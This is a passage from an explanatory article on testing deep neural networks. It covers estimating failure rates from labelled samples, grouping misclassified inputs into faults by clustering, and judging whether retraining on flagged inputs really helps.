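Suppose people label 200 random unflagged pairs and find that the model's answer is wrong in 6 of them. That is an error rate of 3%, with an interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. At that rate the test missed about 2,850 pairs, with a range of about 1,300 to 6,100, so it probably found only about half of the pairs that contain an error. Even if people found no errors in the 200, the interval would extend to 1.9%, or about 1,800 pairs.

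To estimate the overall error rate, the tester has to weight each sample by the size of the group it came from. The estimated total is 3,100 + 2,850 = 5,950 errors in 100,000 pairs, or about 6%. Pooling the samples would overstate the rate at 23% (68 errors in 300 pairs), because flagged pairs make up a third of the labelled sample but only 5% of all pairs.

Starting only from correctly classified seeds avoids stable errors, but the tester should then report how many seeds this left out.

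A sample of suspected failures can give a badly misleading estimate of a model's failure rate. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways to choose 50 to 200 inputs for people to label. In 22 classification settings, accuracy on a random sample differed from accuracy on the full test set by an average of 1.97 percentage points. The method that found the most errors, distance-based surprise, picks inputs on which the network's internal activity is unusual for the predicted class. Accuracy on its samples was off by 73 points. The method is useful for finding failures to study, but the tester needs a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

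### Grouping failures into faults

Many failures can share a cause, and developers usually care more about the number of causes than the number of failures. But papers define "fault" differently, so a reported count of faults is hard to interpret without the paper's definition. In *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, Hu, Guo and colleagues use "fault detection" to mean finding wrongly predicted inputs, a task for which they found 14 different names in 46 papers. *CAFD* (2026) defines faults as the distinct root causes of failures. *TopoMap* (2025) cites a narrower definition, under which a fault must come from a human mistake in development or training.

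The most influential method of counting root causes comes from Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. It groups misclassified pictures in four steps:

1. Collect all the pictures that the model gets wrong, from both the training and test sets.
2. Use a separate pretrained network, VGG-16, to describe each picture by 512 features, then add the correct label and the model's wrong label.
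3. Compress these 514 numbers into fewer dimensions.
4. Find dense groups of similar pictures, called clusters, and discard the pictures that belong to none.

Each cluster counts as one fault. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues took the ten largest clusters for each of two networks. For each cluster, they retrained the network on its original training data plus 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15%. The retrained networks correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of these held-out pictures, all of which the original networks had got wrong. The first network got only 28% right in the other clusters, so retraining mostly helped with the cluster added to the training data.

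Zhang and colleagues repeated the check on images, film reviews and Android apps, using three clusters from each of four datasets. The retrained models improved by 67 to 87 percentage points on the same cluster and by 16 to 32 points on the others.

This is reasonable evidence that one repair can fix a cluster's failures together, but weaker evidence that each cluster has a single cause. Pictures in a cluster look alike and tend to share both the correct label and the wrong one, so retraining on some photographs of cats that the model called dogs will probably help with similar photographs, whatever caused the errors. A stricter check would compare each cluster with a random group of failures that have the same two labels. If retraining on part of the random group helped the rest of that group just as much, the clusters would add little to a list of which labels the model confuses.

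Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is indirect and that discarding unclustered pictures makes the method undercount faults. The number of clusters also depends on the method's settings, and the team tried more than 500 combinations for each model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that how well the clusters separate depends heavily on the choice of feature network. On film reviews, a standard measure of separation, with a maximum of 1, was 0.91 with one language model's features and 0.16 with another's.

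The method was also designed for natural images. In a fuzzer's output, 500 variants of one seed would form a dense cluster only because they are nearly identical, so the tester should remove near duplicates before clustering.

Even an approximate grouping can change which test set looks best. Zhang and colleagues chose sets of 500 to 1,000 film reviews to test one classifier. The table gives averages for three of the methods.

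| How they chose the reviews | Wrong predictions | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 109 | 2.8 |
| Distance-based surprise | 610 | 2.7 |
| Uncertain familiar reviews, plus random unfamiliar ones | 193 | 16.7 |

The surprise method found more than five times as many errors as random selection, but no more clusters. The third method found six times as many clusters as the surprise method, though far fewer errors.

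Hu and colleagues describe another way counts can mislead. Researchers often report the share of all wrongly predicted inputs that a method found. If a model gets 1,000 inputs wrong but testers can label only 100 inputs, even a perfect method scores 10%. A fairer score would divide by 100, the most errors the method could have found.

Developers also can't tell from the clusters what to repair. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) calls it highly challenging to trace a symptom such as poor accuracy to a specific type of fault, and notes that several different fixes may be correct. A tester can sort the failures by correct label, wrong label and type of change, then look at examples from the largest groups. A finding such as "the model misreads speed-limit signs in fog" is useful even if nobody knows which part of the training caused the failures.

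### Whether retraining removes the failures

Developers often add flagged inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. The retrained model usually does much better on similar flagged inputs, but there is weaker evidence that it does better on fresh inputs.

The largest recent gains from retraining are in *FuzzInsight*. Vekariya and colleagues retrained each model on pictures flagged under one coverage measure, then tested it on pictures flagged under the others. Average accuracy on those flagged test pictures rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, and accuracy on the original test pictures hardly changed.

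All the flagged pictures came from the same pool of seeds and the same kinds of change. A model could train on a foggy version of one photograph and then be tested on a blurred version of it. The original test pictures were the seeds, so they are not a fresh test either. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on them rose by more than 3 points, perhaps partly because the model had trained on altered copies of them.

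The comparison of selection rules fits this explanation. On CIFAR-100, retraining on flags from nearly all the seeds raised accuracy on other flagged pictures by 84 points. Retraining on flags chosen by TensorFuzz's rule, which came from about 10% of the seeds, raised it by only 24 points and lowered accuracy on the original pictures by 43 points. The second set of flags was also less varied, which could also explain the difference.

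Testing on previously flagged inputs also overstates the benefit of retraining, because the tester selected inputs the original model got wrong, and a retrained model can hardly do worse on them. Even a network retrained without any flagged inputs would get some of them right, since two training runs of the same network make partly different mistakes.

Studies that measure performance on ordinary data report much smaller gains. In *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), retraining on generated failures raised ordinary test accuracy by almost 3% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on handwritten digits. Adding 1,000 ordinary pictures instead brought no noticeable improvement, so the gains do seem to come from the generated failures.

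*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) has better controls. It tested a network that divides pictures of Mars into types of terrain, and scored it from 0 to 1 by how well the predicted regions overlapped the correct ones. Adding generated pictures to the training data raised the median score by about 0.03 compared with the same amount of extra training on the original data. But only three versions of the method did better than randomly generated pictures, by just 0.01. Most of the gain probably came from the added variety, whether or not the pictures had made the network fail.

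Zhang and colleagues tested retrained models on inputs held out from retraining. The gains were often small or negative when the data was ordinary or only mildly unfamiliar. They were large when half the test set consisted of deliberate attacks, but those inputs came from the same attacks as the retraining inputs.

Retraining only on failures can also harm a model. For a malware detector tested partly on newer apps, the surprise method selected only apps that the detector had misclassified. Retraining on those apps alone reduced its accuracy on the rest by 28 points, while retraining on a random selection raised it by 0.8. If 38% of the flagged inputs are invalid because their original label no longer applies, retraining on them unchecked also teaches the model wrong answers.

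A convincing test of retraining needs new seeds. The tester splits the seeds into two groups before fuzzing, retrains the model on the original training data plus valid failures from the first group, and then fuzzes the old and new models from the second group with the same budget. If retraining worked, a smaller share of seeds should produce a valid failure in the new model. The tester should also try a kind of change not used in retraining, check accuracy on ordinary, unmodified data, and retrain another copy on an equal number of randomly changed pictures for comparison.

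### What a credible report states

Guo and colleagues found that studies of coverage-guided testing use varied datasets, models and measures, and called for more standard evaluation. Until that exists, readers need the following to judge a failure count:

- the versions of the model and software, the source of the seeds, and how many seeds the tester left out
- the kinds of change, their limits, the number of changes per seed and the running time
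- the number of flags, how many of them reproduced, and how many seeds they came from
- the size of the random sample that people labelled, how often they were unsure, and the valid share with its interval
- the share of seeds with at least one valid failure, with its interval
- the errors found in a random sample of unflagged inputs
- the method of grouping failures, and how many failures fitted no group
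- for any retraining, the results on new seeds and on untouched ordinary data
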